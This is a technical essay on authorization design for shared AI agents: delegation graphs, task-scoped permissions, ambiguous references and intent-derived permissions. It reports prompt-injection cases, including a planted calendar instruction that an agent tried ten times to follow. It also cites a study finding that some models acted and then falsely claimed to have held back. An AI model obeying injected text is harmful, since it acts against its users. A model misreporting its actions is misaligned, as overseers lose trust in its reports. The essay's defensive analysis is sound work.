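The printed rules have a related gap when somebody wants to delegate reading but not writing. In Ibrahim and Li's example, Alice has delegated to a coding assistant called Planner. Planner gives a "document-view delegation" to the agent DocReader and a "repository-write delegation" to the agent Copilot. If DocReader reads a document containing a malicious instruction to change the code, DocReader is supposed to not have permission to change it.

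The `delegatee` edge, as published, doesn't specify an action, so DocReader can do whatever Alice can to any object in scope, whether viewing or editing. If the code repository and the document share a scope, DocReader passes the check for writing to the repository. Ibrahim and Li list delegation limited to certain actions as one of their types, and their conditions could test the requested action, but the condition they demonstrate is a time limit. To prevent this, an engineer would have to write that test, define a separate edge for each action or keep the repository in another scope.

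### Tying an agent's authority to the person who asked

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls relationship graphs the closest existing model for what agents need, but criticizes them for treating delegation as a static relationship rather than a transfer of authority for a single task. Several changes would tie Planner's authority to the requesting user.

The company could give each user a separate agent identity by replacing Planner with planner-alice and planner-bob. Alice would delegate only to planner-alice, and Bob only to planner-bob. The published rule then works unchanged, because only Alice's delegations lead to planner-alice, so she must be the human in the theorem.

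Every agent down the chain must also have a separate identity for each user. If planner-alice and planner-bob both delegate to one shared Mailer, then Mailer has both Alice's and Bob's permissions, and the same problem recurs. A company with 1,000 users and 20 agents could need 20,000 identities. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) stresses that when a company retires an agent, it must remove the agent's identity from every connected system. Planner-alice would also still have every permission Alice had delegated to it, even when her request concerned one file.

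**A condition on each user's delegation.** Ibrahim and Li's conditions could also carry the identity of the requesting user:

```
condition for_requester(delegator: string, requester: string) {
  delegator == requester
}
```

Bob's `delegatee` tuple would store his name as the delegator, and every check would include the name of the requesting user. During Alice's request, the names don't match, so Bob's tuple is ignored and Planner can't reach plan-board through him. Mailer can stay shared, because any chain from Bob starts with the same tuple. This is a small change to the overlay, but it depends on trusted software supplying the right name with every check. Like separate identities, it doesn't limit Planner to the current task.

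**A task for each request.** OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* makes each task a principal, which starts with no permissions and receives only those that the work needs. When Alice makes her request, trusted software could create task:41, link it to Planner and give it permission to read plan-v3. Planner's attempt to open a file would then have to pass two checks:

1. May Alice view the file?
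2. May task:41 read the file, and is the agent making the call linked to that task?

The first check fails for plan-board, regardless of what Bob has delegated. The second check stops Planner from opening other files that Alice is allowed to view but that are unrelated to her request.

OpenFGA writes the second check's rule for tools, such as one that sends messages, but the same pattern works for files:

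`can_call: [task] and task from calling_agent`

The first half requires a tuple that lets the task use the tool. The second half requires the task to be linked to the calling agent, which the enforcement point identifies in a contextual tuple sent with the check. An agent that learns the label task:41 can't use the task's permissions unless somebody has linked that agent to the task.

OpenFGA's model links a task to an agent but not to a user, so the application must determine whose name to use in the first check. The company could store `task:41#requester@user:alice` when the task begins and look up the name for each check. Planner must not be able to edit that tuple, or a planted instruction could lead it to change the requester to Bob halfway through the task.

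Tasks take more work to manage because the system has to create tuples for every request, check two subjects instead of one and delete the tuples when the task ends. This probably adds little time. In Ibrahim and Li's benchmark, writing the three tuples for a new delegation and session took a median of about 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder, and a mistake can leave Planner unable to finish or with access it doesn't need.

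OpenFGA's "always allow this" option can also grant permission too broadly when users share an agent. When a user chooses it, the application can give permission to `agent:1#task`, the set of all tasks linked to that agent. If Alice chose it for Planner's mail tool, Bob's tasks would get the permission too. The separate user check would still protect the files, but Bob's tasks could use the tool without his approval. A shared agent needs a narrower set, such as Alice's tasks with Planner.

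GitLab, a software development platform, already combines the identities of user and agent. Under its "composite identity", an agent can do only what its own service account and the user who triggered it are both allowed to do. The access token carries the user's identity, which links the agent's actions to that user. If Planner had its own account, that account's permissions would limit what it could do for anyone, and the requesting user's permissions would narrow that limit for each request.

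Separate identities are reasonable for personal assistants, where each person has a few agents and shares none of them. For an assistant like Planner, tasks are worth the extra work because they limit both whose permissions it uses and what it uses them for.

### When a group shares the agent

Alice and Bob might also talk to Planner together in a shared chat channel. Suppose one of them types, "Summarize the launch plans." Planner could use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, only those of the person who typed the message, or every permission that at least one person in the channel has.

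| Rule | If Alice asks | If Bob asks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: everyone must have access | plan-v3 | plan-v3 |
| Requester only | plan-v3 | plan-v3 and plan-board |
| Union: one person's access is enough | plan-v3 and plan-board | plan-v3 and plan-board |

The union of all members' permissions is the most dangerous default, because it lets anyone in the channel use the permissions of its most privileged member. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calls the intersection of members' permissions "all-of" authority and the union "any-of" authority. It makes all-of the default and requires designers to declare any-of and who qualifies for it.

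Ibrahim and Li's rule effectively gives Planner the union of the permissions of everyone who has delegated to it, including people who aren't in the channel, although no policy declares this. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar approach to revocation in VERA, a system where a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization path remains valid. This avoids interrupting Bob's work when Alice withdraws her delegation, but the agent shouldn't use Bob's authorization to continue Alice's own request.

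Using only the requester's permissions works well if the reply is private. In the channel, though, Bob's question would produce a summary of plan-board that Alice could read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends managing an agent's permissions consistently with those of the people who will receive its output. Let V(u) be the documents that user u may view, q the requesting user and G the people who will see the answer. A sensible default is then:

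Readable documents = V(q) ∩ ⋂ V(u), for every u in G

This gives the requester's own permissions for a private reply and the intersection for a reply in the channel. If the shared answer would leave something out, Planner could offer to answer Bob privately, as long as the offer doesn't reveal plan-board to Alice.

The default works for answers but not for deliberate sharing. Alice may want to send plan-v3 to someone who can't yet open it, and a rule requiring the recipient to already have access would always stop her, so the separate permission to send a file has to cover that case. The intersection also becomes less useful as a channel grows. If a contractor with very little access joins, Planner can tell the group almost nothing. A company also has to decide whether newcomers may read earlier messages, since Planner chose the answers in them for a smaller audience.

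For actions other than reading, whose authority the agent needs depends on the task. If Alice and Bob must both approve a payment, Planner needs authority from both. If either organizer may move a meeting, authority from one is enough. *SARC* adds that some constraints apply only to a particular combination of people. A contract between two parties, for instance, can't be applied to an action that only one of them authorized, so the framework requires each constraint to specify whose authority must be present.

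Permissions are also separate from preferences. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models the agent's choice of an action a as a constrained optimization:

maximize Σ wᵢUᵢ(a) subject to a ∈ F

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, wᵢ is the weight given to that user, and F is the set of actions that the policy allows. The paper's version also includes each user's private context and level of authority. If Bob is senior to Alice, his preference for a detailed summary might count for more. But giving him more weight doesn't add any actions to F, so Planner still can't describe plan-board in front of Alice.

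Language models can lose track of these distinctions in conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people, reports that the assistants could prioritize a less senior person's instruction or settle conflicting requests inconsistently. It also found ambiguity over which user an agent's autonomous decision belongs to. Suppose Bob writes "Get the launch plan ready" and Alice adds "Yes, send it to Alex." Software can record who wrote each message, but someone still has to decide whether Alice has made a new request or only endorsed Bob's. It is safer to treat her message as a new task with her as the requesting user, because Planner then can't send plan-board on her instruction alone.

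The same review warns that one user's messages can remain in a shared assistant's memory and change how it later behaves toward other users. Memory can also carry information past a file's permissions. If Planner summarizes plan-board for Bob on Monday and saves its notes, it could use them to answer Alice's question on Tuesday without opening the file, so no check on plan-board would take place. The notes need the same access restrictions as the document they came from, and Planner has to pass a check on Alice's access before it reads them for her.

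## When a request could mean more than one object

Once the system has recorded Alice as the requesting user, it can check any file against her permissions. But the check requires an exact identifier, and Alice said only "the launch plan". Each file Planner proposes therefore raises two questions: whether Planner may use it for Alice, and whether it is the file she meant.

| | Alice meant this file | Alice meant another file |
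|---|---|---|
| The check passes | Planner sends the right file | Planner sends the wrong file |
| The check fails | Planner can't do what she asked | The check stops a mistake by luck |

An access check can tell the rows of this table apart, but not the columns. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) makes a similar distinction between choosing the right tool and choosing the right target. In one of its examples, an agent told to "email Alex about the launch" correctly picks the email tool but writes to the wrong Alex.

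### Candidate sets

For an object reference m, the candidate set C(m) contains every object that remains plausible given the words of the request and the recorded details of each object, such as its title, owner and date. The reference is ambiguous when more than one candidate remains, that is, when |C(m)| > 1. Alice's request contains two ambiguous references:

- C("the launch plan") = {plan-v3, plan-board}
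- C("Alex") = {Alex Reed, Alex Moss}

An action is right only if the agent interprets every reference in the request correctly. If Alice asks for an email and her request could mean either of two plans and either of two people, the agent could send four different emails, only one of which she wants.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri want the search for candidates to return too many rather than too few, because later steps can't restore one that the search missed. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal assistants, warns against choosing a candidate too early. In its example, a user calls both her mother and her mother-in-law "mom". If the software picks one when it first reads the word, nothing in the stored record will show that the link was a guess. A bank transfer labeled "mom living expenses" doesn't help, since it could be to either woman. The paper's design keeps both candidates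 until a second source, such as a family document or the user's confirmation, shows which is meant. Planner's memory needs the same care, because a stored guess that "Alex" means Alex Moss could misdirect Alice's mail for months.

### Filtering by what the user may see

The authorization graph can shrink a candidate set. With V(q) again standing for the documents that the requesting user q may view, the filtered set is:

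C(m, q) = C(m) ∩ V(q)

| | "the launch plan" | "Alex" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks | plan-v3 | Alex Reed, Alex Moss |
| Bob asks | plan-v3, plan-board | Alex Reed, Alex Moss |

A program can compute the filtered set with a list query or by checking each candidate separately. Either way, it must use the requesting user's permissions, not Planner's pooled ones.

The filter doesn't help with "Alex", because Alice and Bob are each allowed to write to either man. Filtering combinations of document and recipient can sometimes narrow the choice. If company policy lets Alice send plan-v3 only to colleagues, the filter removes the combination of plan-v3 and Alex Moss, leaving only Alex Reed.

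Permissions are evidence of which object a user means, because people mostly ask for things they can use. The evidence is imperfect because people are sometimes wrong about what they can use.

### When the filter removes the right answer

Suppose Bob described the board version of the plan in a meeting, and Alice assumes that she can open it. She asks Planner to send Alex "the launch plan", meaning plan-board. Without the filter, Planner might choose plan-board, the check would fail, and Alice would learn that she has no access. With the filter, plan-v3 is the only candidate left, and its check passes. Alex receives a document that Alice did not mean to send, and nothing in the logs looks wrong.

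The same thing can happen with recipients. If Alice meant Alex Moss but policy forbids sending him the plan, a filter that removes forbidden combinations leaves only Alex Reed, and Planner writes to him instead.

Keeping permission separate from confidence helps avoid sending the wrong file. Suppose the context suggests a 60% chance that Alice meant plan-board and a 40% chance that she meant plan-v3, but the program isn't permitted to use plan-board. If it removes plan-board from the candidates and rescales the remaining probabilities, it will assign plan-v3 a probability of 100%. The lack of permission doesn't change which file Alice probably meant, so the probability of plan-v3 should stay at 40%, which is too low for the program to send anything. Keeping it at 40% requires a component outside the language model that can see both files, and acting on that figure can reveal that a second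 file exists.

### How often agents choose the wrong object

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between choosing a tool and using it. The system gives each candidate e a score s(m, e) from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the reference m. If ê is the best candidate and e₂ the runner-up, the gate allows the action only when both of these conditions hold:

s(m, ê) > τ and s(m, ê) − s(m, e₂) > δ

The threshold τ excludes weak matches, and the margin δ excludes near ties. Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. If Alex Reed scores 0.85 and Alex Moss 0.80, Reed passes the threshold but leads by only 0.05, so Planner has to ask. If Moss scores 0.30 instead, Reed leads by 0.55 and Planner can go ahead.

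The researchers tested six methods with five models on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods had to act every time, while the two gated ones could ask or defer.

| Method | Task success | Wrong-object actions |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Show only tools similar in meaning to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% |
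| Show only tools the task needs next | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| Retrieve candidate objects, then act | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Threshold and margin | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% |

No run used the wrong tool. Retrieving the candidates for the model made no difference, so the agents' problem was having to pick one rather than failing to find the alternatives.

The gates also blocked correct actions. With the threshold and margin, wrong-object actions fell by 26 percentage points, but task success fell by 42. So for each mistake it prevented, the gate blocked more than one action that the direct method got right. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible candidate. Their scores imply that only five of the 60 tasks had no right answer, so the available information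 did identify the object in most of the tasks where the gate prevented an action.

The error rate of about a quarter also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The results by task type imply that 13 tasks produced 65 of the direct method's 78 errors. Five of the 13 were the tasks with no right answer, where any action counted as an error. The other eight depended on dates or timing, and all five models failed all eight, often by moving an internal "launch sync" meeting instead of the launch event. The tasks with several versions of a document, which most resemble Alice's two plans, produced no errors. Name collisions produced errors in 20% of runs.

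The study shows that an agent can choose the right tool every time and still act on the wrong object, but not how often this happens in a real company. The gate also relied on prompting the model to compare candidates rather than on calculated scores, so a well-tuned margin might block fewer good actions. The test environments had no permissions, so the study can't show whether filtering by permission would have helped.

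### When an agent may act

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, start from the claims that a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the name. By their standard, an agent may act only if each such claim meets one of three conditions:

1. **Settled.** What the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returned one.
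2. **Resolved.** The agent raised the doubt with the user, who answered it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
3. **Disclosed.** The agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

In her request, Alice assumes there is one launch plan and one Alex. Since nobody can reliably recall a sent email, disclosure works only if Mailer waits a while before sending the message.

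Zhao and colleagues built 16 kinds of task to find out what agents do in practice. In each, the agent had a search tool, a tool for opening records and one action that it couldn't undo. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra), varying what the search showed about a second matching record. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking.

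| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier models could report the count correctly when asked, but many still acted on the record they had already seen. They acted in 8% of runs when they opened the second record before deciding, compared with 74% when they didn't open it. The models chose whether to open it, so some of the difference may reflect how cautious each model was. The newest models opened the second record every time the search counted it, and never acted in those runs.

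Sending is riskier than the table suggests. When asked to send a record's details to an outside address, the earlier models did so in about 44% of runs on average, even when both matches were listed. They were also more likely to act on an ambiguous record if the instruction named a unique one first. With such instructions, 29 of the 36 acted on the ambiguous record at least a third of the time. Alice's request has a similar form once the filter has settled the plan. Zhao and colleagues didn't run either variation on the three newest models.

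Given a note that other records might match, the newest models were just as reluctant to act when only one record existed, and acted in 4% to 13% of runs. If every search result carried such a note, Planner would ask Alice about nearly everything.

### What a filtered search hides

With no sign of a second record, even the newest models acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that better models can't fix this. Take two worlds, w with one matching record and w′ with two, in which every permitted lookup returns results with the same probabilities. Let π be any way of choosing the agent's next move, and let α(π) be the probability that the agent acts before asking a question. Then:

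α(π) in world w = α(π) in world w′

The proof goes step by step. The agent chooses each move from what it has seen, so its first move has the same probabilities in both worlds. The lookup results then have the same probabilities too, and so does the next move. If the lookups differ slightly, the two values of α can differ by at most ε, the largest gap between the worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts. A prompt that urges caution doesn't help, because it reduces action equally in both worlds.

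Searching with Alice's permissions creates this situation. Suppose that in one case plan-v3 is the only launch plan, and in another plan-board also exists but Alice isn't allowed to see it. A well-built filter returns only plan-v3 in both cases, so Planner can't know to be more careful in the second. Zhao and colleagues didn't study permissions, but their proof applies to any search that completely hides a match.

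This limit comes from keeping the plan secret. If Planner asked a question only when a hidden plan existed, Alice could infer from the question that the plan existed. A company therefore can't both conceal plan-board completely and have Planner take extra care when it exists.

Planner could behave the same way in both worlds by naming the file it has chosen before it sends anything: "I'm about to send 'Launch plan v3', edited on Tuesday, to Alex Reed." Alice can then notice that it isn't the board version, and the message reveals nothing about hidden files. However, every email would need either her confirmation or a short delay during which she can object. If the existence of plan-board isn't secret, the search can simply return its title and say that Alice has no access. Many companies could probably do this for most of their documents, and Planner would then tell Alice that it can't send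 the file she asked for, instead of silently sending another one.

Software also hides matches for reasons unrelated to security. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools, some from test benchmarks and the rest from collections that developers use to build agents. Among the tools from those collections that limit the number of results, about 40% give no sign that more exist, usually because they drop the underlying service's notice. Most of these tools return at least ten results, so two launch plans would both appear. The risk is greatest with a tool that returns only the first match.

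### Two customers with the same name

The retail part of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, contains such a tool. It finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. This works in the original data because no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and tested 13 earlier models on them with a simulated user. They compared four versions of the lookup. In the results below, the user knows their own street address and gives it if asked.

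| Lookup | Changes to the wrong account | Leaks of the other customer's data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

The agents completed 66.0% of tasks when the data contained only one such customer. The newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol still changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when they used the original lookup.

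Showing every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but it let agents read both customers' profiles and repeat details from the wrong one. Masking the house numbers fixed most of that but created a different leak, because agents read out the possible addresses to find out which customer they were talking to. They named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

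When two customers match, the street check withholds both accounts and the lookup returns an error asking for a street address. It returns an account only if the address matches. As long as the user tells the truth, this design keeps the agent from leaking or confusing the accounts, which explains the zeros. The more informative result is that the check didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. The check doesn't replace authentication, since anyone who knows the customer's address could pass it.

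A similar approach could work for Alice. Planner asks which launch plan she means and passes her answer to the search service, which returns a matching file that she may view or reports that it found none. If she says "the board version", the service reports no match, whether or not plan-board exists. Planner then sends nothing, and Alice learns only that Planner can't get that file for her. The error message in the retail version reveals that two customers match, so to keep plan-board secret, the search service must instead ask for a detail no matter how many files it finds.

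### When to ask

The law on human agents has long dealt with ambiguous instructions. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law. Under that summary, if an instruction is ambiguous because of facts the agent has no notice of, the agent may act on a reasonable reading, even if it turns out to be wrong. But if the agent "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations", the agent ordinarily has no authority to act and must ask.

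*R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, decided by the Supreme Court of Missouri in 1978, shows who pays when an agent doesn't ask what an ambiguous instruction means. In July 1972, while trading in Occidental Petroleum was suspended, David Leahy told his broker to buy 1,000 shares once the market had opened and trading had resumed. The broker placed the order during the suspension, which committed Leahy to an opening price of $18.25. By the time Leahy learned of the purchase, the shares were selling for $16, and he refused to pay. The brokerage sold them for $13.25 and sued him for the difference. The court held that the broker should have noticed that the instruction could mean two things, and it left the loss with the brokerage.

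An instruction can also become ambiguous after someone gives it. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) concerned a man who was selling a property for monthly installments. He told the company handling the payments to pass his share to his former wife as child support. The buyers then paid off the balance at once, and the company sent her $9,749.31. The court ruled that the company should have asked him first. Similarly, "the launch plan" may be clear when someone gives an instruction but become ambiguous when someone saves a second launch plan.

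These cases concern people and companies, so they apply to software only by analogy, but they show what a permission filter changes. A human assistant who knew about both plans would have to ask Alice which one she meant. Planner searches with Alice's permissions, so it has no notice of plan-board and no reason to ask. But whoever set up the filter knows that it hides files and can require confirmation before anything leaves the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) makes an agent's authority depend on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and a belief is hard to call reasonable if it rests on a search that the company designed to leave out some files.

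Neither the 1958 rule nor the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose takes account of how likely a mistake is. A cost-based rule would. If p is the probability that Planner's best candidate is right, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of interrupting Alice, Planner should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

If opening the wrong file is twice as bad as interrupting the user, Planner can go ahead whenever it is more than 50% sure. If emailing the wrong person is 500 times as bad, it needs to be more than 99.8% sure. Models' estimates of their own confidence are unlikely to be that precise, so for outgoing mail, weighing errors against interruptions leads to much the same behavior as the strict rule, which is to ask whenever a second candidate remains.

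Human habits are a poor guide to when an agent should ask which object a request means. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. The builders almost never asked about an ambiguous "that" or "the previous one". They guessed, and sometimes had to rebuild. Language models given the same conversations asked about such references more often. Guessing is sensible when someone is watching and a mistake means replacing a few blocks, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to an outside agency.

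### What a question costs and reveals

A clarifying question helps only if the answer shows which candidate the user means. In the retail tests, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning which account was right. Ten of those changes followed a reply that didn't distinguish between the two customers. "Is this the right Alex?" is a weak question because a busy user may just say yes. Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend naming each candidate with a distinguishing detail, such as "Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success".

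Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to ask follow-up questions during τ-bench tasks. In simplified form, the reward for a question Q with answer A was:

R = log P(goal | Q, A) − log P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal, so a question earns a reward only if the answer makes that goal more probable. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added about 0.3 steps per task. An untrained version, tested separately, asked about four questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. In that test the agents failed more than 80% of tasks with or without questions, so the benefits and drawbacks of asking could be quite different for a stronger agent.

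Letting the model decide when to ask is risky. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one clear and one with a reason not to proceed. To score on a pair, a model had to complete the first task and decline or ask about the second. The best model succeeded on 53% of the pairs involving an ambiguous action. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to report information. In a small share of runs, they acted and then claimed to have held back. These models predate the newest ones that Zhao and colleagues tested, which were much more careful whenever a search revealed a second record. Even so, the enforcement point in front of Mailer can apply a simple rule that doesn't depend on the model. It blocks each message until every reference in the request has one identifier. Where several candidates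 remained, that identifier must come from Alice's own reply.

A clarifying question can disclose information. If Planner asks Alice, "Do you mean plan-v3 or plan-board?", she learns that a board version exists, and the file's real title might reveal more. "I found two plans but can only show you one" still reveals that a second plan exists. The default for answers in a shared channel should therefore also apply to questions, so that Planner names only files that everyone who will see the question may view.

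When Bob asks for "the launch plan" in a channel that he shares with Alice, he could mean plan-v3 or plan-board, but Planner may name only plan-v3 there. Planner should ask Bob privately which one he means. Asking in the channel would either reveal plan-board to Alice or, if Planner offered only plan-v3, push Bob toward the wrong file.

The same limits should apply to people's names. Alice knows both men called Alex, so Planner can name them. But if Alex Moss appeared only in Bob's address book, offering him as an option would reveal to Alice whom Bob writes to. The component that searches for candidates should therefore apply these limits before passing the results to the language model. Otherwise, an agent that needs to tell two candidates apart will read out whatever details it has, as the masked addresses in the retail tests show.

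## Deriving permissions from what the user asked

Even when Planner has identified which plan and which Alex the user means, it usually has permission to use far more than the one file and one address the job needs. Several recent proposals derive this smaller set of permissions from the request and delete it when the work ends.

A request states a goal, though, and doesn't list permissions. Surapani and colleagues call the missing record an "authorization envelope". It specifies which operations, objects and recipients a task allows, how long the permission lasts and how far agents may delegate it. Something has to turn Alice's five-word request into that record before Planner starts work.

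### From a sentence to tuples

Jordan Potti's Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC) gives this job to a separate language model call, as *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t* (2026) explains. Alice's request would go through these steps:

1. Trusted software loads Alice's address book.
2. The separate model, or parser, reads her message and the address book. It reads no mail, documents or web pages, so text that an attacker has planted there can't influence it.
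3. The parser resolves the names and produces one tuple for each permitted action, such as `file:read#plan-v3` and `email:send#alex.reed@company.example`.
4. The software stores the tuples in OpenFGA with an expiry time.
5. Planner starts work. Before each tool call, OpenFGA looks for a matching tuple, and the call fails if there isn't one.

If a message from the outside agency contains a planted instruction to forward the plan to another address, Planner may try to follow it, but the check fails because no tuple includes that address. The attacker can't redefine "Alex" either, because the parser resolved the name before Planner read anything. The parser adds about 5.5 seconds to each request, and each check takes about 9 milliseconds.

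Potti lets the parser use only the address book because attackers can influence most other sources. A calendar invitation can list a stranger as a colleague. But in Potti's example, the parser turns a user's mention of a meeting report into an exact file path, which it couldn't have learned from an address book. To resolve "the launch plan", a parser would need search results, which may include titles from outsiders who have shared files with Alice.

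A company can also block some actions regardless of what the user asks for. IBAC does this with OpenFGA's "but not" rule, so a tuple blocking all shell commands overrides any permission the parser writes by mistake.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. Potti tested each of IBAC's two modes in 240 runs, combining 40 AgentDojo tasks with six kinds of injection. Strict mode grants only what the user explicitly asked for. Permissive mode adds prerequisites and actions that the request reasonably implies.

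| | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0 of 240 | 3 of 240 |
| Tasks finished without help | 33.3% | 65.8% |

In one run, a user asked where a dinner was, and the parser granted permission to read the calendar. The calendar entry contained an injected instruction to create an event with a stranger. The agent followed the instruction and tried to create the event ten times, but every attempt failed because the parser had not granted permission to create events. The agent then gave the user the name of the restaurant.

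All three successful attacks happened because permissive mode had granted wildcards, such as permission to send mail to anyone. Strict mode blocked the same attacks by naming specific recipients and events.

Potti's figures for finished tasks are harder to interpret. A third of 40 tasks isn't a whole number, but 33.3% and 65.8% match 80 and 158 of 240 runs, so the percentages are probably shares of runs. Potti also traces "16 strict-mode failures" to missing prerequisites, such as permission to search files, but 16 failures would fit a one-third success rate only if there were 24 tasks. It is therefore unclear what count supports Potti's estimate that strict mode would finish about 80% of tasks if users approved the missing permissions.

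The test was also narrow. AgentDojo contains 629 injection tasks for four kinds of agent, according to *CausalArmor*, so 240 runs cover well under half of it. Its attacks are fixed in advance, but someone who knew that permissive mode grants wildcards could write instructions that stay within them. Even under a strict grant, a tuple that fixes the recipient doesn't restrict the message, so a planted line could still make Planner send Alex Reed false figures unless another rule covers the contents of the call.

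### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, an earlier defense, also enforces security outside the model's reasoning, but it follows data through the whole task. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin, so a policy can block email to an address that came from a stranger's document. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL as separating planning from data processing, with policy checks at each tool call.

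IBAC requires the recipient to be known before the work begins, while CaMeL can let the program find an address during the task and check it based on its source. Potti concedes that CaMeL can catch a suspicious value inside a permitted call and IBAC can't. However, a company can add IBAC to an existing agent without a new interpreter.

Potti reports that CaMeL finished 77% of AgentDojo tasks, well ahead of either IBAC mode, but the comparison is rough because IBAC ran on so little of the benchmark. CaMeL wouldn't help Alice with her two contacts named Alex, because an address from her own address book has a trustworthy origin whether or not it belongs to the right Alex.

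### The wrong Alex, enforced exactly

Suppose the parser picks Alex Moss by mistake. It writes `email:send#alex.moss@agency.example`, Mailer sends the plan to the agency, and every check passes. If Planner reads Alice's recent mail before Mailer sends anything, it may work out that she meant Alex Reed. But its attempt to email Reed fails because no tuple permits it, just as an attacker's attempt would.

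Two separate things have to go right here. Let P be the policy that the parser writes:

- **Parsing:** what P permits ⊆ what Alice meant to allow
- **Enforcement:** what the system lets through ⊆ what P permits

The enforcement condition simplifies one from Zhou and Zhang, who give an example of how it can fail even when the policy is correct. A user approves sending one summary to one person, and the policy records both limits. But the system then issues a credential that allows "send mail" without either limit. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

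A program can check the enforcement condition if the policy and each tool's effects are described precisely enough, and if every tool action must pass through the check. It can't check the parsing condition this way, because only Alice knows what she meant. IBAC's checks are deterministic, as Potti emphasizes, but only once the parser has written the tuples. Isolating the parser from untrusted text helps protect against prompt injection, but it doesn't resolve an honest request that could refer to either of two people.

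Some parsing errors are easy to prevent, though. Ordinary code can count the contacts called Alex and, if there are several, write no tuple until Alice has chosen one. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* similarly recommends granting nothing and asking the user to be more specific when the software can't match a name to an identifier. Falling back on a broad grant would defeat the purpose of deriving permissions from the request.

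### How often models misread a request

Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, measured parsing errors on messages to an IT help desk. Their system turns a request like "I need to do experiments with the robot arm" into a rule that lets one user reach one service. They wrote 50 scenarios for an invented university and phrased each in nine ways, giving 450 test requests. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected rule exactly.

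| Type of request | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.5 (122b) | Llama 3.3 (70b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every identifier | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Refers to things by context ("our GitLab") | 96.0% | 96.0% | 78.7% |
| Only implies the change ("GitLab is not working") | 94.7% | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| All requests | 96.9% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

These results come from a small network with 252 users, devices and other entries. In larger networks, Llama's accuracy fell below 20%, but it recovered to over 80% when a search step gave the model only the relevant entries. The best result with that step was 98.7%, or about six wrong rules in 450.

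The models made errors on some requests much more often than average. Wessner and colleagues took a few requests that had caused errors and ran each one 100 times. When a message asked for a named person to have access "to the server for code deployment", Qwen chose the wrong server in 73% of runs, an error similar to picking the wrong Alex. When another message only implied that the access should come from the person's own PC, GPT-4.1 left out that restriction in 60% of runs, which made the grant too wide.

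The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, so current error rates are probably lower. But each request in the test had one right answer, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle messages that remain ambiguous even to a careful reader. Unlike IBAC, NLAC also requires both the people responsible for the user's department and those responsible for the service to approve a new rule before it takes effect. An error rate of 3% is easier to accept when someone who knows the robot arm reviews every change.

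*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) builds on OAuth, the standard way to give a program limited access to a person's account with another service. OAuth access tokens carry scopes, which are labels such as "read mail" that specify what kind of access the token allows. In this design, a trusted proxy records the user's original request. When the agent asks for scopes, the server that issues tokens compares them with that request and refuses any that the task doesn't need.

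No suitable test data existed, so the researchers built the ASTRA data set from 12 public collections of tools. They had a model write 1,056 tasks for each number of tools, from one to three, and then simulated agents asking for both the right tools and wrong ones. GPT-4o was the matcher and judged each requested tool separately.

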